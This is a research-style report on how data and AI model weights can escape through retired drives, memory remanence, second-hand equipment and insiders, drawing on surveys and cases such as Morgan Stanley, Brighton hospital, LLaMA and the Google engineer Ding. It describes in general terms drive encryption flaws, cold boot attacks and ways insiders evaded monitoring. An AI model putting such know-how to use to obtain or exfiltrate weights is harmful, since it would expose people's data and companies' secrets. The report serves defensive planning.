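In several models, the password and the key had no mathematical connection. The drive checked the password before granting access, but it stored everything needed to recover the key. Someone who got around the check could read all the data without knowing any secret. These are the results, together with the manufacturers' responses as reported by CERT Coordination Center's *Self-encrypting hard drives do not adequately protect data* (2018), a vulnerability notice, and TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*:

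| Drives | Finding | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial MX100, MX200, MX300 | Compromised | Firmware update |
| Samsung T3, T5 (portable) | Compromised | Firmware update |
| SanDisk X600 | Probably compromised | Firmware update |
| Samsung 840 EVO, 850 EVO | Depends on how the owner sets the lock | Advice to use software encryption |
| Samsung 950 PRO (NVMe) | Probably safe | Same advice, for all non-portable drives |

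The Samsung 840 EVO had another flaw that matters for disposal. When the owner set a password, the drive wrote a protected copy of the key, but the old unprotected copy could remain elsewhere in the flash for the same reason that old files do. Samsung told the researchers that, starting with the 850 EVO, its drives store this information at a fixed location, so a new version overwrites the old one.

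BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, used a drive's built-in encryption instead of its own whenever the drive supported it, so many users relied on faulty drives without knowing it. Microsoft changed this default in a preview of the next Windows 10 version. On computers already using the drive's encryption, changing the setting left existing data as it was until someone encrypted it again.

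It is uncertain how far this applies to AI servers. All nine drives were consumer or ordinary business models, and only the 950 PRO used NVMe. Seagate told the CERT Coordination Center that its certified self-encrypting drives were not vulnerable and that independent laboratories had validated them. The center's notice also lists Intel as unaffected, but it lists the status of 14 of its 22 vendor entries as unknown, including Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, SK Hynix and Toshiba. Meijer and van Gastel warn that the tests for compliance with the drive standards check only whether a drive responds correctly to commands, so a drive can pass even if its locking doesn't protect the data.

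The flaws are most dangerous for drives that leave unwiped, such as failed or stolen drives, because the lock is their only protection. A drive that has destroyed its key is safe even if its password check was worthless. However, Wei and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that dismantling an encrypting drive cannot show whether the key was destroyed, because the data on the chips looks random either way. They considered it too optimistic to assume that manufacturers who had made mistakes in ordinary erase commands would destroy keys correctly.

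Meijer and van Gastel recommend adding software encryption, preferably open source and audited. The server's processor then encrypts the data before it reaches the drive, so the drive's flaws no longer matter much. This protects a discarded drive only if the key is stored elsewhere. If the key is on a boot drive in the same server, a recycler who receives the complete machine gets both the key and the encrypted data.

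### What memory keeps after the power goes off

Software encryption keeps its key in the server's main memory while the machine runs, a weakness that self-encrypting drives were supposed to avoid. This memory, called DRAM, holds each bit as a tiny charge that leaks away unless it is constantly refreshed. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman et al., 2008) showed that DRAM keeps its contents for a time after the power fails, contrary to what many people assumed. In the computers tested, the contents took from a few seconds to about half a minute to disappear at normal temperatures. When the memory was cooled to about −50°C, more than 99% of the bits were still correct after ten minutes without power. That was enough to recover disk encryption keys, including BitLocker's.

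This attack, known as a cold boot attack, requires physical access to a machine that was on moments earlier. It threatens servers that an intruder or a dishonest technician can reach while they are running. By the time a server has spent a day on a loading dock, its DRAM has lost its contents. The exception is memory built to keep data without power, such as Intel's discontinued Optane modules, which operators should treat like drives.

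Memory may also retain data through slower effects. Wei and colleagues cite research by Peter Gutmann on how memory chips, including DRAM, can keep an imprint of earlier data. Model weights could plausibly leave such an imprint, since they can stay in the same place in memory for weeks. But recovering terabytes of weights this way would go far beyond anything in these studies, and unwiped drives are a more urgent problem for any company that has them.

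The memory in AI accelerators, called high-bandwidth memory, consists of DRAM chips stacked next to the processor in the same package. It probably loses its data quickly once the power is off, because it runs hot and charge leaks faster from hot chips. An attacker can't unplug a stack and move it to another computer, as Halderman and colleagues did with ordinary memory modules, and would more likely have to restart the accelerator and read the memory before anything cleared it. We can't tell from the 2008 measurements how long data would last in these newer chips.

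Data can also leak between programs while a machine stays on. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits found that some graphics processors did not clear a small, fast working area called local memory after each program, so another program on the same processor could read what was left. On one AMD card, they collected about 181 MB for each question put to a language model, enough to reconstruct its answer accurately. The flaw also affected Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination processors, but not the NVIDIA devices they tested. The attacker has to run code on the same processor at about the same time, so the flaw is a risk for shared computers but not for retired ones.

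### Small flash chips that keep passwords

A retired server also has flash memory outside its drives, in small chips on the motherboard, the management controller and many network cards. These chips hold firmware and settings, and they keep their contents for years without power. Some advanced network cards are small computers with their own operating system and storage. None of these chips is likely to hold a whole model, but they may hold passwords, network keys and certificates.

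Researchers have paid them less attention. *Exposing data remanence in sanitized NOR flash* (2025) reports that data can survive standard wiping in NOR flash, which often stores firmware. The work was about small internet-connected devices, so its recovery rates may not apply to server boards. The phone from the Flash Memory Summit is also a useful comparison, because it used a kind of chip found in some management controllers and network cards.

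An ordinary factory reset may leave the old password readable if the device, like a drive, writes new settings to a fresh part of the flash. A thief needs to recover only a few bytes to get a password, compared with hundreds of gigabytes for a model. The operator can make leftover credentials useless, even after the board has left the building, by changing the password on every system that still accepts it and revoking the old keys and certificates.

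## Surveys of data left on second-hand equipment

Researchers buy used devices and search them for earlier owners' data to learn how often people wipe devices badly or not at all, since laboratory tests only show how wiping can fail. The failure rates are high, but most of the devices are ordinary disks and memory sticks from online auctions, so the rates are hard to apply to an AI company.

### Old data on drives sold as new

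Schneider, Lautner and colleagues (2021), in *In Search of Lost Data*, examined 614 USB flash drives sold as new and recovered earlier users' data from 75 of them, or 12%. They ordered most of the drives in 2018 through Alibaba, an online marketplace where Chinese manufacturers sell directly, and chose very cheap ones at about $2 to $4 each. They copied each drive completely, then ran file carvers, which search raw data for patterns typical of pictures, documents and other files and can find files that the drive no longer lists.

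Two of the 75 drives held identical pictures that someone had saved and deleted shortly before shipping, probably as a test. The researchers attributed the data on the other 73 to reused memory chips. Recyclers in China remove chips from discarded electronics and resell them, and some manufacturers, knowingly or not, build them into drives sold as new. Leftover files showed that some of the chips had come from smart TVs, printers and voice recorders. One drive contained 10,298 images, most of them private.

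The 12% figure in this 2021 conference paper needs correcting. *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence* (Schneider, Fukami and colleagues, 2025), the same team's enlarged study, found data on 76 of 1,211 low-cost drives, or 6%. If the larger sample includes the original 614 drives, as the counts suggest, only one of the nearly 600 added drives held data. The team also tested 435 expensive drives and found no evidence of reused chips. In the first sample, the drives with data were concentrated among three suppliers, which fits the earlier point that wiping failures come in groups.

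A data center's recycler may resell a device's memory instead of destroying it. Most USB drives use chips that combine the memory with its controller, so old data can remain readable when a chip moves to a new product. Some server management controllers and network cards use similar chips, which could still hold passwords when resold. Model weights are much less likely to leak this way, because a server SSD spreads its data over many memory chips and has a separate controller. One resold chip would probably hold only a scrambled fragment.

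### Used disks since 2003

Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, then graduate students at MIT, carried out the first large survey. According to MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers*, they bought 158 used disks from eBay and other sellers for less than $1,000. Of these, 129 worked, and only 12 had no recoverable data. Sellers had formatted about 60% of the disks, but formatting leaves most of the contents in place. One formatted disk still held more than 5,000 credit card numbers.

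The share of disks reported to hold data depends on what is counted, even for the same 129 disks. *In The Wild Residual Data Research and Privacy* (Glisson, Storer and colleagues, 2016), a review of such surveys, subtracts the 12 clean disks and counts 117 (91%) with deleted data. CBS News' *Haunted By Ghosts Of Hard Drives Past* reports that 69 (53%) had recoverable files and 49 (38%) had "significant personal information". In 2012 the UK's data protection regulator, using a stricter definition, reported that about one in ten of 200 used drives held highly sensitive information, according to Forensics Wiki's *Residual data on used equipment*.

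Garfinkel continued to buy used disks, and *New Directions in Disk Forensics* (Garfinkel, 2006) reported on 236 of them. Of these, 176 worked, and sellers had properly cleared 33. Software that searched for credit card numbers found 15,613 different ones, including a few false matches, and 11,609 of them were on a single disk from a medical center's main database. An AI company's sensitive data could be similarly concentrated on the drives from its inference servers.

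*The 2008 Analysis of Information Remaining on Disks Offered for Sale* (Jones, Dardick and colleagues, 2009) examined 338 disks from five countries. Buyers acquired the disks singly or in small batches, so that one seller's habits would not dominate the sample, and hid the disks' origin from the analysts. Of the 219 readable disks, 61 (28%) were clean. The paper's conclusion gives 36%, which doesn't match its own country figures. The share of clean disks ranged from 5% in the United States to 53% in Germany, where only 17 disks were readable.

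Some of these disks held the kind of secret that matters for unreleased hardware. One apparently came from a major phone maker and contained images of circuits, what looked like test data, and documents marked confidential. The information was already fairly old, so a competitor might not have learned much from it. Another disk held design documents and test launch procedures from a US government contractor.

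### Who paid for the later surveys

Several surveys come from companies that benefit from alarming results. Fortune's *People Leave a Scary Amount of Data on Hard Drives Before Selling Them* (2016) reports that Blancco, which sells erasure software, bought 200 used drives on eBay and Craigslist. ITPro's *90% of second-hand storage contains personal and business data* covers a survey by the security company Kaspersky. TechRadar's *Millions of deleted files recovered in hard drives purchased online* reports results from Secure Data Recovery, a file recovery company. Jones and colleagues received funding from the telecommunications company BT and from Sims Lifecycle Services, a disposal firm.

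The University of Hertfordshire examined disks bought in 2018 for Comparitech, a technology review website. Abertay University's *Researchers recover 75,000 'deleted' files from pre-owned USB drives* (2020) describes a study in which 98 of 100 drives looked empty but only 32 were properly wiped.

The table counts any leftover data, however trivial, and leaves out unreadable devices where the surveys report them separately.

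| Survey | Devices counted | Share with data left | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel and Shelat, 2003 | 129 disks | 91% | University |
| Garfinkel, 2006 | 176 disks | 81% | University |
| Jones and colleagues, 2009 | 219 disks | 72% | BT and a **disposal firm** |
| Blancco, 2016 | 200 disks and SSDs | 78% | **Erasure software firm** |
| Comparitech, 2018 disks | About 168 disks | 70% | Product review website |
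| Abertay University, 2020 | 100 USB drives | 68% | University |
| Kaspersky | 185 mixed devices | 89% | Security software firm |
| Secure Data Recovery | 70 disks | 50% | Data recovery firm |

Commercial funding doesn't seem to explain the high rates, since the highest figure comes from MIT and the lowest from a company. It is less clear whether sellers have become better at erasing data. Comparitech reports that the share of disks with recoverable data rose from 38% in 2007 to 59% in 2018, but far more of the 2007 disks were unreadable. Among readable disks, the share rose less, from about 61% to 70%, and the two samples may not be comparable.

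### Discarded corporate routers

Routers direct traffic between networks and can store the keys needed to access them. The security company ESET was equipping a test laboratory when it noticed that some of its second-hand routers still had their old settings. *How I (could've) stolen your corporate secrets for $100* (Camp, 2023) describes the larger test that followed, which used 18 second-hand routers of a kind common in company networks. One did not work and two were a matching pair counted as one, which left 16 configurations to look for.

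Camp's team recovered the full configurations of nine of 16 second-hand routers, or 56%, using only the routers' normal commands and the manufacturers' tools. Five routers were clean, and two revealed only network addresses. All nine configurations identified the former owner. Eight contained keys that routers use to recognize each other, and seven contained credentials for private network connections. The former owners included a data center company, a business that managed networks for financial technology firms and a multinational technology company.

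With only 16 routers, the rate could easily have been a third or three-quarters. Camp also never connected the routers to a network, so nobody knows how many of the credentials still worked. Even so, the data on a router could be worth far more than the router itself. ESET (2023) cites an average price of about $2,800 for stolen access to a company's network, while routers like these sell for $50 to $150. A thief seeking model weights would still have to reach them from the network, but would start with a map of the network and possibly a way in.

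### What the surveys cannot measure

A company wants to know what share of its retired drives leave with readable data. The surveys measure something else, which is the share of *devices on sale* that have readable data. The two are related like this:

share of retired drives exposed = share that reach the market × share of those that are readable

The main reason not to apply the rates in the table to a large operator is that surveys never include the drives a company destroys properly. For example, a company might retire 10,000 drives, destroy 9,990 and lose track of ten, which end up on eBay. If six of the ten are readable, a survey of them would give a failure rate of 60%, but the company's actual rate is 0.06%. Many of the surveyed devices also came from households and small businesses, which rarely have anyone responsible for disposal.

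Other problems make the surveys underestimate what sellers leave behind. Glisson and colleagues point out that resellers may have altered a device before researchers bought it, so a clean disk doesn't prove that its first owner wiped it. In the older surveys, researchers set aside around a third of the disks because they didn't work. Jones and colleagues thought that many of these disks probably still held everything that was on them when they failed. The surveys relied mainly on software that anyone can get, so they would have missed data that could only be recovered by reading the memory chips directly.

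Because a readable disk doesn't show who was at fault, Garfinkel contacted 20 organizations and classified 17 cases by cause. In five, the owner had trusted someone who failed to protect the data, such as a consultant who "upgraded" a car dealership's computers and sold the old drives. Three cases resulted from poor training and two from indifference, while seven remained unexplained. This is better evidence than the guesses in most surveys, but 17 cases from the early 2000s cannot show which cause is most common now.

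Camp had even less success. A manufacturer said it had hired a disposal firm, and some other owners said they had paid for shredding. A data center company blamed a contractor. One owner claimed that its router had been stolen but never produced a police report. Any of these accounts could be true, but examining the routers would not confirm them.

### The missing survey of data center drives

There seems to be no published survey of drives from large, modern data centers. The nearest substitute is nearly two decades old. For *The 2008 Australian study of remnant data*, Valli and Woodward (2012) bought 48 lots at auctions, mostly server disks, because they wanted equipment from large companies and government. They do not report what share of the 48 still held data, and their choice of equipment would make such a figure hard to generalize. However, many of their finds also appear in the five-country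 survey, where 25 of the Australian disks still held data and 13 were clean.

Their individual finds are more useful than the rate. One lot was a complete 1.8 TB array from a chemical supplier, with data less than three weeks old. An array spreads files over several disks, and one buyer got the whole set. The same could happen with a model split across a server's drives. Four disks from a mining company held passwords and the control software for its processing plant, and cost just over $60. A server sold as unable to start still had a pension fund's administrator passwords on its drives.

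Many sellers advertised that their disks came from banks, insurers or mining companies. A thief looking for weights could use such listings to choose disks by their source, so a targeted purchase is much more likely to succeed than a random sample of eBay disks would suggest.

The drives in current AI servers can encrypt everything they store, whereas Secure Data Recovery found only one encrypted disk among the 100 it bought. If an operator hasn't set the drives' locks, or the locks are faulty, the data on a drive that escapes the disposal process stays readable unless a later holder wipes it, which the surveys give little reason to expect.

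### What a low failure rate means for a large operator

An operator hundreds of times more careful than the sellers in these surveys would still leave some drives readable. An NVIDIA DGX B300 has eight accelerators and eight cache drives, so a site with 100,000 accelerators in such servers would have 100,000 cache drives to retire. The failure rates in the table below are illustrative. A drive counts as readable if neither wiping nor encryption protects its data. The last column assumes that the operator tests a random sample of drives and that the test always detects readable data.

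| Failure rate | Readable drives among 100,000 | Drives to test for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | About 26,000 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 95,000 |

Testing a few hundred drives can expose a bad process, but no sample can show that a process never fails. Testing a few drives from every batch is better for catching failures that affect a whole batch. If someone forgot to lock a rack of drives, almost any drive from that rack would reveal it.

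Not every readable drive would expose a model. The earlier example assumed that 80% of inference drives held weights and that half of those had a full copy or could be completed. A failure rate of 0.1% would therefore leave about 40 usable copies among the 100 readable drives. If all 40 went to random buyers, and 5% of those buyers recognized the files, about two of them would be exposed. Garfinkel similarly suggested that few people report finding data on used disks because most buyers never notice it. A buyer who had sought out that company's equipment, however, would recognize the files every time.

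## Cases of data lost with decommissioned servers and drives

The surveys of second-hand equipment rarely show how a drive got from its owner to the market. Regulators can often find out, because they can demand contracts, invoices and emails. The cases they have documented involve banks and hospitals, not AI developers, but a retired AI server may change hands in the same way, from a contractor to a subcontractor to a buyer.

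### Morgan Stanley's data center closures

In 2016 the bank Morgan Stanley closed the two main data centers of its wealth management business, in New York and Ohio. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), an order settling the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the bank's brokerage arm. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. About 4,900 devices left the two sites. Many could not store data, but 53 were disk arrays containing about 1,000 hard drives in total, and some devices held unencrypted customer records. About 8,000 backup tapes also left one of the sites.

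The bank hired a moving and storage company that had no experience of destroying data, but that had bid for the work together with an electronic waste specialist. Under the contract, the specialist would wipe the drives and resell them, and the bank would get 60–70% of the proceeds. However, the bank formally approved only the mover, on the basis that the mover would not use subcontractors, and never vetted the specialist.

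The arrangement worked for a short time. The specialist logged every device in a database that the bank could have checked at any time, but nobody there did. Then, without telling the bank, the mover stopped using the specialist and started selling the drives to another company, while still billing the bank for wiping them. The new buyer was able to wipe drives, but the mover never asked it to, and the buyer understood that they had already been wiped. It resold them, and some appeared on an online auction site with customer data still on them.

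The bank had several chances to notice that something was wrong. The specialist's certificates of destruction stopped arriving, and the mover instead sent documents on the letterhead of the new buyer, an unfamiliar company. The mover called these certificates of destruction too, but they only confirmed that the buyer had taken possession of the drives. The bank also seems never to have asked for its share of the resale money, which would have been a natural time to find out who was selling what. In March 2017 the bank learned of problems with the mover's record-keeping, but two months later it lowered the mover's risk rating from moderate to low.

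In October 2017, nearly a year after the project ended, an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed the bank that he had bought some of its drives online and could read the data. The bank bought the drives back and began an investigation, but it did not notify the roughly 15 million affected customers until July 2020. In June 2021 it obtained another 14 drives from a later buyer, and 13 of them held customer data. That share is higher than in any of the surveys, as expected for drives that nobody had wiped. Most of the drives were still missing when the SEC issued its order in September 2022.

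The disk arrays are the closest parallel to a model spread over several drives. An array splits each file across its disks, and reading a file normally requires most of the disks, in the right order. The bank's rules therefore advised against moving several drives from one array together without secure transport. The mover took the arrays away with the drives still in place, and the new buyer resold them that way. An AI company that sold a server with its eight cache drives inside would make the same mistake. Splitting protects weights better than customer records, because even a fragment of a customer list exposes the people in it, but it protects neither if one buyer gets all the drives.

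### Tapes and certificates that proved little

The bank's rules required an approved vendor to destroy backup tapes within 24 hours of receiving them, and the bank to check a random sample afterwards. According to the SEC, these rules were not followed for any of the 40,000 tapes that the mover handled in two projects. For the 8,000 from the data center closure, the only evidence of destruction is an email that the new buyer sent about 18 months later. In it, the buyer said that another company had burned the tapes, and that the lot number in the bank's question was not the one the buyer had used. The tapes may well have been burned, but an AI company whose backups included a current model would want better evidence.

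Even drives that a contractor has destroyed can be difficult to account for. In 2017 the mover removed 61 servers containing 244 drives from a New Jersey site, and its certificate listed the servers but not the drives. The bank requested a corrected certificate, but the serial numbers on it did not match the bank's records. Each drive carried more than one serial number, and the mover and the bank had recorded different ones. The drives had already been destroyed, so the bank had to use information from the manufacturers to resolve the mismatch.

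### Branch servers with encryption turned off

Morgan Stanley's other loss involved small branch-office servers that stored fragments of recently opened documents, so that staff did not have to fetch them from a data center each time. The servers could encrypt their data, but the bank did not turn encryption on until 2018. Even then, a flaw in the manufacturer's software left data already on the servers unencrypted unless it was overwritten.

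The bank retired about 500 of these servers in 2019. In February 2020 it realized that four were missing, and a fuller inventory in 2021 found another 38 branch devices missing. S&P Global, citing a Reuters report on court papers, writes that the company later recovered servers that had gone missing after a transfer to a vendor in 2019. But the SEC order describes all 42 devices as missing, and it is unclear whether the two accounts refer to the same machines.

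This loss is more relevant to AI servers than the data center closures are. The cache drives in a DGX B300 also depend on the operator to set their locks. An inference server typically writes a model to its drives once and then only reads it. With a flaw like the one in the branch servers, a model loaded before someone turned on encryption would stay readable while it remained on the drive.

The two losses cost Morgan Stanley at least $155 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, imposed a $60 million penalty on two of the group's banks. The OCC (2020) listed failures including poor checks on subcontracting and the lack of a proper inventory of the customer data on the retired devices. The SEC penalty added $35 million, and the agency's head of enforcement called the failures "astonishing" in the press release *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million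 for Extensive Failures* (2022). Morgan Stanley also settled a lawsuit by customers for $60 million. These sums relate almost entirely to customer privacy, so they are a poor guide to what losing a model would cost.

### Drives stolen in Brighton and Walldorf

In September and October 2010, about 1,000 drives were awaiting destruction in a room with a keypad lock at Brighton General Hospital in England. The hospital trust's IT provider brought in a contractor to destroy them on site. The contractor removed at least 252 drives in five days, according to *NHS Trust fined £325,000 following data breach affecting thousands of patients*, a statement by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Some held details of patients' HIV treatment and of staff members' criminal convictions.

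The trust could not explain how the contractor had taken the drives. The IT provider's staff supervised the work most of the time, and the contractor was not thought to know the door code. However, the contractor would have gone out for breaks, and the hospital was open to the public. The contractor took 252 drives in five days, or about 50 a day, so presumably nobody was comparing the number destroyed with the number that had been in the room.

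In December 2010 a data recovery company bought four of the drives through an online auction. The regulator was assured that no others were affected. In April 2011 a university reported that one of its students had bought 20 more, according to Out-Law News' *NHS Trust to appeal against £325k patient data breach fine*. The actual number of missing drives was more than 60 times the first count, which was corrected only after the student's purchase was reported.

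The trust disputed the fine. Its chief executive argued that it had used an experienced provider, reported the loss voluntarily and recovered every drive that reached eBay. The trust said it could not afford £325,000 and would appeal, but Digital Health's *Brighton pays data breach fine* (2012) cites the trust's annual report as showing that it had paid £260,000, the reduced amount for early payment. In the same annual report, the trust said it was confident that no patient data had entered the public domain, which may be true, but recovering the drives does not show that nobody copied them.

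In the third case, DatacenterDynamics, citing the technology site The Register, reports that four SSDs disappeared from a site of the German software company SAP in Walldorf in November 2022. Someone had moved them from a data center that SAP considered secure to an unsecured building in the same complex, and a thief took them from there. Nobody searched people leaving the data center. An SAP employee later bought one of the drives on eBay and found the personal records of more than 100 colleagues on it. The other three had not been found at the time of the report.

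SAP said it had no evidence that confidential customer data or personal information had left the company on these disks, which is hard to reconcile with what the employee reportedly found. This was reportedly the fifth time in two years that disks had gone missing from its European data centers. It is not clear whether the four drives had been retired, and no figure for the cost is public. An AI company would have the same weak point, because failed parts leave its server room every day and have to be kept somewhere until the next step.

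### Recent cases at hospitals, governments and a retailer

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public case of model weights lost through a discarded or returned drive. The disposal losses reported in 2025 and 2026 involved more ordinary owners than AI developers. AI hardware attracts thieves, but *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes thefts of equipment in transit, and new equipment has no weights on it.

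In the most serious recent case, two hospitals in Hokkaido, Japan, replaced old equipment and paid a local waste company to destroy the hard drives. In June 2025, someone who had bought one of the drives at an online auction told the authorities that it held hospital data. According to Xinhua's *Improper disposal of hard drives triggers massive data breach* (2026), investigators traced 33 drives to the two hospitals and confirmed that the drives held information on about 187,000 patients and staff. As many as 510,000 people could be affected. The organization that runs the hospitals has filed a criminal complaint against the waste company.

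Hokkaido Medical Center's *Apology and Report on the Handling of Personal Information* (2026) states that the hospital had explicitly ordered the contractor to shred the drives. The Japan Times (2019) reported a similar, earlier case in which 18 drives with taxpayers' data from Kanagawa Prefecture went to a recycling firm for scrapping, but one of the firm's employees auctioned them online. One man bought nine and alerted the prefecture. The other nine were still missing when officials disclosed the loss.

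Data can also leak through returned drives. Benchmark.pl's *Oddał dysk do Amazonu* (2026) describes a customer who sent a faulty drive back to Amazon for a refund. Almost two years later, the customer was contacted by a stranger in Germany who now had the drive, with the customer's family photos and confidential documents still on it. This is a single consumer's experience, but an AI company that returns a failed drive under warranty relies on much the same process.

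### Which controls would have stopped the losses

Encryption would have protected the data in all of these cases if the owner had turned it on before storing anything and kept the keys elsewhere. It would not have stopped anyone from taking the drives. The last column below gives the check that would most likely have prevented that.

| Case | Who had the drives | How the owner found out | Check that would have kept the drives from leaving readable |
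|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley data centers | Mover, then an unvetted buyer | A buyer's email, nearly a year after the project | Wiping them before the mover arrived |
| Morgan Stanley branches | Unclear | Its own inventory, up to several years later | Tracking each device until its destruction |
| Brighton | Contractor on site | Two sets of buyers, after about two and six months | Counting the drives every day |
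| SAP | Unclear | An employee's purchase on eBay | Locked storage outside the server room |
| Kanagawa | Recycler's employee | A buyer, within months | Watching the destruction |
| Hokkaido | Waste company | A buyer | Watching the destruction |

Most of the losses in the table came from failures of contracting and supervision. The only technical fault was a flaw in Morgan Stanley's encryption software, and it mattered partly because the bank had left the encryption off for years. None of the losses came from a drive that falsely reported a successful wipe, as one drive did in laboratory tests by Wei and colleagues.

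But public cases are bound to understate technical failures. The buyers in these cases noticed the data because it was easy to read. If a failed wipe leaves data that can be recovered only by reading the memory chips directly, the buyer sees an empty drive and has nothing to report. A company that learned only from these cases would supervise its contractors well but might never test whether its wiping works.

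Contractors also have an incentive to sell drives they were hired to destroy, because they get paid twice and the customer can't easily tell from a certificate whether a drive was destroyed. Morgan Stanley's mover charged for wiping that nobody did and also sold the drives. The temptation grows with the equipment's resale value, so AI companies have reason to expect more of it than a hospital with old office computers.

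### Why lost weights might never become public

A loss like these becomes public only if someone notices the data, traces it to its owner and reports it, and the owner or a regulator then discloses it. Each step is more likely when the data is personal. A buyer who opens a folder of medical records can tell at once that it should not be there and can usually see which hospital it came from. Data protection laws also commonly require organizations to report such losses to regulators or the people affected. The Hokkaido Medical Center published its notice because it could not rule out that outsiders had seen patients' information.

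A buyer who finds model weights sees very large files of numbers, perhaps with no company name on them. Many buyers would format the drive. Someone who recognizes the files, or who bought the drive to get them, has good reasons to keep quiet.

The owner also has reasons to keep the loss quiet. There are no patients or customers to notify, and an announcement could alarm investors and business partners. Whoever has the drive would also learn from it what they have. Officials in Kanagawa faced this problem when they had to ask anyone who came across the missing data not to disclose it.

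Some disclosure duties could still apply. Companies listed on US stock markets must disclose security incidents that are material to investors, but each company initially decides what is material. Under California's 2025 frontier AI law, stolen weights are a reportable incident only if the theft results in death or injury, and the report goes to the state, not the public. Even when the duty is clear, disclosure may be slow. Morgan Stanley took almost three years to notify its customers, and the Hokkaido case became public a year after the buyer's report.

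The absence of public cases is therefore weak evidence that no weights have been lost this way. If each loss had, for illustration, a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 60% chance that ten separate losses produced no public case (0.95¹⁰). If the chance were 50%, as it might be for hospital records, ten losses would almost certainly produce at least one public case.

Many of the machines that have run the strongest recent models have also probably not reached a recycler yet, because companies usually keep servers for several years. If data leaks from their drives, and buyers take as long to come forward as they did with Morgan Stanley, the first reports may not appear until the late 2020s. By then the models will have lost most of their commercial value, but a buyer could have been using them for months or years.

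## Cases of theft and leaks by employees and trusted recipients

No employee is publicly confirmed to have stolen a leading model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed weight theft of any kind as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light in the year since. The report mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

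In 2024, however, RAND wrote that at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had already leaked and could not be retrieved. The models were Meta's LLaMA and one from the French company Mistral. Both developers had given the files to selected outsiders, so nobody had to break in. This is presumably why the later report doesn't count the leaks as theft.

### Two models that leaked through trusted recipients

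In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that someone posted the model on the message board 4chan on March 3, about a week after Meta began taking requests. They shared it as a torrent, which lets everyone who downloads a file pass it on, so Meta had no central copy to take down. In a June letter (US Senate, 2023), senators asked Meta how it had assessed the risk of the release and what it was changing now that anyone could get the model.

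The largest version of LLaMA had 65 billion parameters. Stored at 16 bits each, they take up about 130 GB, which fits on a cheap USB stick.

The Mistral model appeared in January 2024 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, under the name "miqu-1-70b". According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, users suspected Mistral because the model expected prompts in Mistral's format. It also came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model. The copy was quantized, meaning its weights were stored at lower precision to save space, but people still used it.

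Mensch added that the copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify where a file came from. Mistral may have used it to trace the leak to a customer, but he didn't say. A watermark can only help trace a leak after someone has found the copy.

The more people receive a model, the harder it is to contain. As an illustration, if each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 63% with 100 recipients and over 99% with 500. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require the ability to read all its weights, so a developer can often let outsiders run it without giving them the files.

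In both cases, the leak became known because someone posted the model publicly. A recipient who quietly sold a copy to one buyer would not have attracted that attention, so these two cases can't show how often that happens.

### A year of uploads from Google

The best-documented insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The files he took described the chips and servers in Google's AI data centers, including the TPUs that Google designs, and the software that lets thousands of chips work on one model. They apparently did not include any weights.

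According to the indictment, Ding copied more than 1,000 files to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022. He changed their format before uploading them, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection. Within weeks of the first uploads, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as its chief technology officer. He later founded an AI company in China while still working for Google.

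Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when it detected Ding uploading more files from China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any Google information he held. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself as the head of his own company at an investor conference in Beijing. Its staff searched his older network activity only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on days when he was in China.

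The evidence had therefore been in Google's logs for about 19 months before anyone looked for it. Weights would be harder to take this way. If, for illustration, Ding's files averaged 1 MB each, he took about 1 GB in a year. Kimi K3's weights are roughly 1,500 times larger, so network monitoring would be much more likely to catch their transfer. File size doesn't protect secrets about unreleased hardware in the same way, because a few documents can describe a whole chip.

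### Chip secrets on photographs and paper

In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometer manufacturing process. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. One of the three had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chip manufacturing equipment. Prosecutors alleged that between 2023 and 2025 he repeatedly got former colleagues to give him access to confidential documents, which he photographed to help his new employer win orders from TSMC. TSMC detected unusual activity through its own monitoring and reported it. Prosecutors asked for prison terms of 14, nine and seven years.

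In a newer case, US prosecutors charged three engineers in San Jose in February 2026 with stealing secret information about phone processors from Google and other companies and taking some of that information to Iran. Google's security systems had flagged one of the engineers in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. Like Ding, she signed a statement; in hers, she denied sharing Google's confidential information outside the company. Prosecutors allege that the group also photographed hundreds of computer screens.

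Photographing a screen or carrying out printed pages involves no file transfer that network monitors could detect. A South Korean court convicted a former employee of the memory maker SK Hynix who had printed thousands of pages before leaving for the Chinese company Huawei. Neither method would work for model weights because the files are too large. At one byte per character and about 3,000 characters per page, printing the weights of Kimi K3 would take about 500 million pages.

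### Employees on their way out

Intel sued a former engineer in 2025 over files that he allegedly copied after learning that the company was laying him off. According to the complaint, Intel's software stopped him from copying files to an external drive, but five days later he connected a different kind of storage device and copied about 18,000 files. If the allegations are true, Intel had a clear warning five days before he copied the files. A device that can hold 18,000 files may also be able to hold a model, so this method is more relevant to the theft of weights than taking photographs is.

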